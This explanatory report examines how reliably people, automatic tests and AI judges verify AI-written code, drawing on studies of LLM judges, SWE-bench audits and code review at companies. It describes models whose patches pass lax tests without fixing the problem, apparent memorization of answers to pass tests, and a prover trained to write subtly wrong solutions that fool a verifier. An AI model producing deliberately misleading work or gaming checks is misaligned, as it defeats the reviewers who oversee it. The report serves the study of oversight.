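Developers would need human reviewers less if a model could reliably judge programs by itself. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as judges of 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the models. The judges saw the task description and the function, but no tests or reference solution.

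The researchers used test results to determine whether a function was correct, so they first checked the tests. They removed 27 of the 460 tasks because an empty or dummy function could pass, and another 59 because the supplied solution failed. The most accurate judge, GPT-4-turbo, still accepted 50% of the wrong functions. This is close to the 51% in the first Munich course, though the functions were very different.

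Other AI judges reject too much. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models correct programs and asked whether they met the requirements. On one set of short Python tasks, the models accepted these shares:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
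| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

Jin and Chen suggest that asking a model to explain and repair code leads it to assume that something is wrong with the code. Critics are usually asked to do both, which may be one reason they report problems that don't exist. But on another set of tasks, Claude accepted more correct programs when it also had to explain its verdict.

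With a different instruction, GPT-4o approved 85.4% of correct programs, up from 52.4%. The model first summarised what the program should do, then what the code actually did, and then compared the two. The increase may partly reflect leniency, because Jin and Chen tested only correct code, and a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. Newer models may also be less likely to reject correct code or approve incorrect code, so these rates should not be applied to current AI judges.

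### When the critic and the author share blind spots

A critic that finds errors in 70% of faulty programs may still find none of a particular type. For that type, $c$ is 0 and the detection rate is $s$, so the critic cannot help, and it may do harm if the reviewer checks less carefully because of it. Such gaps are more likely when the same model writes and reviews the code, just as students may overlook an error that they also made in their own programs.

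At OpenAI, the same underlying model both writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that this weakened the reviews. Authors revised the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and the share it found in Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. Trębacz and colleagues still consider the reviewer "similarly effective" on both.

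The lower rates on Codex's code are consistent with shared blind spots, but the two kinds of code may also contain different bugs. The test with known bugs could not settle the question because its bugs came from comments that an earlier OpenAI review model made and people confirmed. A bug that all of OpenAI's models overlook would never have entered the test. To find such bugs, researchers would need code whose errors they know from another source, such as thorough tests or user reports.

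Shared blind spots would matter even more if a developer trained the author model on verdicts that people gave with the critic's help, because bugs that both models miss would make up a growing share of those that remain. Running the program can reveal some of these bugs, since the result does not depend on either model's assessment of the code. But if the critic also chooses the test inputs and expected outputs, it can repeat the author model's error in the tests.

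### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Developers can also change how the model writes its solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics, not code, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. Its answers improved, but its solutions became long and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than solutions the model wrote before the training.

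To prevent this, the researchers trained two models against each other in several rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Then a much larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions that the verifier would rate as correct. The researchers told the prover to write a correct solution half of the time and a subtly wrong one the other half. They rewarded convincing solutions that were correct or wrong as instructed, and penalized those that were not. They then trained the next verifier on the wrong solutions, which made it harder to fool.

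One of the wrong solutions concerns two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars. The solution adds up the areas, then gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounds this up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays 100 dollars. The correct quotient is 2.875, which means three gallons and 75 dollars each. The division is the only error, and a hurried reader could easily miss it.

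For the main test, 75 contractors judged equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging solutions that the prover had been told to make correct. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. But the model trained only for correct answers still solved more problems than the prover, whose solutions were clearer.

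It is less certain that people find the deliberately misleading solutions harder to judge after more training. The contractors' accuracy on these fell from round to round, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The contractors saw solutions from earlier rounds first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the trend.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, a model similar to the prover would be a poor critic in this kind of training.

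Kirchner and colleagues name code as a future use of their training method. The method needs known correct answers, which for programs would have to come from tests. It might prevent the tangled code that raters in Wen and colleagues' study found hard to follow. It would probably help less with errors like the one in the Collatz loop, because that code was already short and easy to read.

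## Automatic tests in place of raters, and where human approval still decides

A developer can remove raters from training by using automatic tests to set the reward. The model writes several programs for each task, and software runs each program on tests the model has not seen. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. GRPO, the training method that Rad and colleagues studied, compares each program's reward with the average for that task. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

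Tests cost less than human raters, and their results are not affected by fatigue or by how tidy the code looks. But incomplete tests can miss errors, just as raters can. Wen and colleagues' reward, which was based on only two easy tests, was an extreme case.

It is harder to establish how far tests have replaced raters. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audit tests that developers use to measure their models' skill, but neither reports how much of OpenAI's own training relies on test results and how much on human ratings. They do show how often tests taken from real software projects give the wrong result, and a reward based on similar tests would be wrong in the same ways.

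### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The developers who fixed the problem wrote these tests to check their own solution. The other hidden tests check that the patch has not broken anything else.

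OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description does not mention this name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

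OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had confidently estimated the share at between 5% and 10%. Expert review evidently does not guarantee that a problem is sound, since three engineers had independently checked each one before OpenAI included it.

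In training, a test like the one for `get_annotation` would penalize correct patches. If none of the model's attempts used the expected name, all of them would fail and the model would learn nothing. If one attempt used it because the model remembered the project's real code, training would reward memorization. OpenAI saw signs of such memorization in its model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release that introduced it.

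### Tests that accept faulty code

An audit that starts from a model's failures tends to miss tests that are too lax, because lax tests make a problem easier to pass. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, looked for such tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken, while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

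The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. Both figures may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks make up only 70%. Some of those passes may have been incomplete fixes that the tests accepted, and others may have been lucky guesses about what a strict test required.

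*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of a lax test from SWE-bench Verified. In Django, a framework for building websites, a function called `escape()` converts special characters so that a browser displays them as text. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to handle the converted text. The task is to change how `escape()` works, so a complete patch must also adjust `urlize()`. The tests check only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that leaves `urlize()` unchanged passes them all, and a reviewer who ran the same tests would see nothing wrong.

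*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap in tests. Sometimes the tests never run part of the code that a patch affects, as with `urlize()`. Sometimes they run the code but check too little of what it does. Measuring which lines the tests run would not reveal the second kind. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a tool for finding both kinds. It generates tests on which a model's patch and the original developers' patch behave differently. Someone still has to decide whether a difference is an error, because two correct patches can behave differently where the task doesn't specify what should happen.

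### What maintainers made of patches that had passed

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They judged whether they would merge a patch into the main version of the software, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. By METR's count, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

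METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. But the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that these projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed would still not be merged. The adjustment is uncertain, because with only 47 patches the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%.

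The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so their rejections do not mean that the tests had accepted faulty code half of the time. The Decoder, a news site, emphasises the functional errors, but METR's account by model is more mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches that passed the tests but failed at their main purpose than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Claude 4 Opus had many more patches that were faulted only for poor code quality.

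The study also has no detection rate, because nobody established independently which patches were correct. The maintainers knew the patches had passed automatic tests but could not run their usual checks, so they may have missed some errors. They are experts on their own projects and tended to reject patches, whereas the Munich students tended to accept them. The maintainers' verdicts show what expert review can add after tests, but they don't show what less skilled paid raters would add.

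The 31 patches that had failed their tests allow a small check of whether tests reject valid patches. Maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one of 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately examined the problems on which models failed most often. METR's sample is also so small that the true share of such problems could be almost a fifth.

### Voting for one of two programs

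People still decide when nobody has written tests, as is the case for most requests on BigCodeArena. Users there compare two programs and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both bad". About 36% of the requests concerned websites and 16% games. Tests can check whether a button works, but they can't easily measure which of two travel pages looks better.

Zhuo and colleagues collected over 14,000 conversations in five months and kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two requests and in which the code had been run. They did not collect comparable votes from people who could not run the code, so the study cannot show how much running it improves human judgement. Of the 15 AI judges predicting the votes, 13 did better when given the results of running the code. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two did worse, by about 8 and 10 points.

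To check the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again. They had to run all the code and could spend up to ten minutes on each comparison. One agreed with 80.4% of the original votes and the other with 86.0%, while the two agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The voters were about as consistent with the experts as the experts were with each other. This supports using the votes to measure preferences, but it doesn't show that the preferred code is correct, because if both programs fail on a rare input that nobody tries, everyone can agree on the winner and miss the error.

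The users' behaviour makes this likely. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users tried out a program's interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. In sessions with React, the most common web framework on the site, users clicked about six times on average. One user, who had asked for an event planner, created a single test event to see whether the form worked, then complained that the design was boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours.

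If voters seldom notice an error, appearance can decide the vote. Suppose one of two programs is correct and the other has a subtle error. A voter notices the error with probability $d$ and then votes for the correct program. Otherwise, she votes on other grounds, and the correct program wins with probability $s$. Its overall chance of winning is

$$d+(1-d)\,s.$$

If voters detect 30% of such errors ($d = 0.3$) and the two programs look equally good ($s = 0.5$), they choose the correct one 65% of the time. If the faulty program looks better ($s = 0.2$), they choose the correct one only 44% of the time, and training on their votes would favour the faulty program. With $s$ still at 0.2, voters who detected 60% of such errors would choose the correct program 68% of the time.

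The student results are only a rough guide to the value of $d$. Students judged one program at a time against a fixed assignment, while these voters compared two programs and wrote the request themselves. Many voters were probably also more skilled than beginners, because Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site to open-source programmers and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to vote.

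### Accepting a model's edits

Some programming assistants suggest changes while a person works and record which ones the user accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records from a software company, and counted a developer as an AI user in any month with at least one accepted line from the assistant Cursor. This is a sensible measure of use, but accepting a line doesn't necessarily mean the developer judged it correct. A developer may accept an edit to see what happens when it runs, or because repairing it will be quicker than starting again. Professional programmers in laboratory studies also called code useful when they knew it was faulty.

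If an AI developer treated a user's acceptance of an edit as approval, a subtly wrong edit would receive as much reward as a correct one. Checking later whether the user had kept the edit would remove some wrong approvals, but only where the user had run into the error by then. Such records are therefore better evidence of what people find helpful than of whether the code works.

The people who accept edits range from professionals to office workers who cannot read the code. The student results are most relevant to beginners who can read a program but do not trace it carefully. Even the students had an advantage over many end users, because they had just solved the same task. He et al. cite research by Fawzy et al. in which the ability to check and debug AI-written code remained concentrated among experienced developers.

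### Merging twice as many changes

In many companies, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the product. A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, with the help of AI.

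Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
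| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests were approved by a human without comment, before and after. These reviewers may have read the code carefully, but the records cannot show whether they did. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. Even a flat merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because more lenient review also keeps the rate high.

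The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures, but it does not show that reviewers caught the subtle errors. People revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 merged changes were faulty and colleagues reverted 10 of them, the revert rate would be 1%. The rate would still be 1% if 100 were faulty but colleagues found and reverted only 10 because fewer people had read the code.

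Other data from the company are inconclusive. At the April 2026 level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code, but errors on rare inputs can take much longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

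Lower coverage means human reviewers stop fewer faulty changes, however good they are. If they stopped half of the faulty changes they looked at, they would stop about 45% of all faulty changes at 89% coverage and 34% at 68% coverage. The one-half figure comes from the students and is not an estimate for these professionals. Automatic reviewers may stop some of the rest, but He and colleagues did not measure how many.

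Open-source projects show a similar strain, though the figures vary by project. In repositories from 224 organisations working on AI, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a human review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), this gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit many unreviewed changes may account for it. He et al. likewise found that AI-written changes were no less likely to receive a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. The lower review rate may therefore have more to do with how many changes some contributors submit than with any special trust in AI.

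*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it covers, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of the pull requests written with AI, and projects approved work by people with little ownership faster than work by core members. Such contributors may know less about the task than the Munich students did, and often nobody checks their judgement.

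When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. At the company the paper studied, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

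Reviewers can also approve a change because it passes tests that don't show whether it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them did not show that the change had worked. A reviewer could have discovered this by running the tests on the old code first, which requires no skill in reading code.

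### Intent, usefulness and readability

Tests can only check requirements that someone has thought to include. In the case of the mathematical function with three faults, neither a model nor a reviewer could have known from the description that the tests would require all three repairs. The person who wants the program can often clarify what it should do without reading any code. A low detection rate is therefore no reason to ignore what users say about their intentions or about whether a program is useful to them.

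Judging readability requires someone who can read the code, and preferably someone who will have to maintain it. Szych and Schwerk found that developers' reviews raised many points about whether code was ready for real use that correctness tests could not reveal. But people agree less on these points than on correctness. In Auckland, students' marks matched tutors' marks less closely on style than on correctness, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once accepted.

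People can also write down what a correct solution must do and leave the checking to software. At Google, Shi and colleagues had a model draft a list of requirements for each of 50 bugs. Engineers corrected 44 of the lists, for instance by removing requirements that merely copied details of the known fix, a flaw that also makes tests reject correct code. An AI judge used the corrected lists to assess 115 patches that had passed their tests. It accepted 93% of the patches the engineers considered valid, but about a third of the patches it accepted were ones the engineers had agreed to reject.
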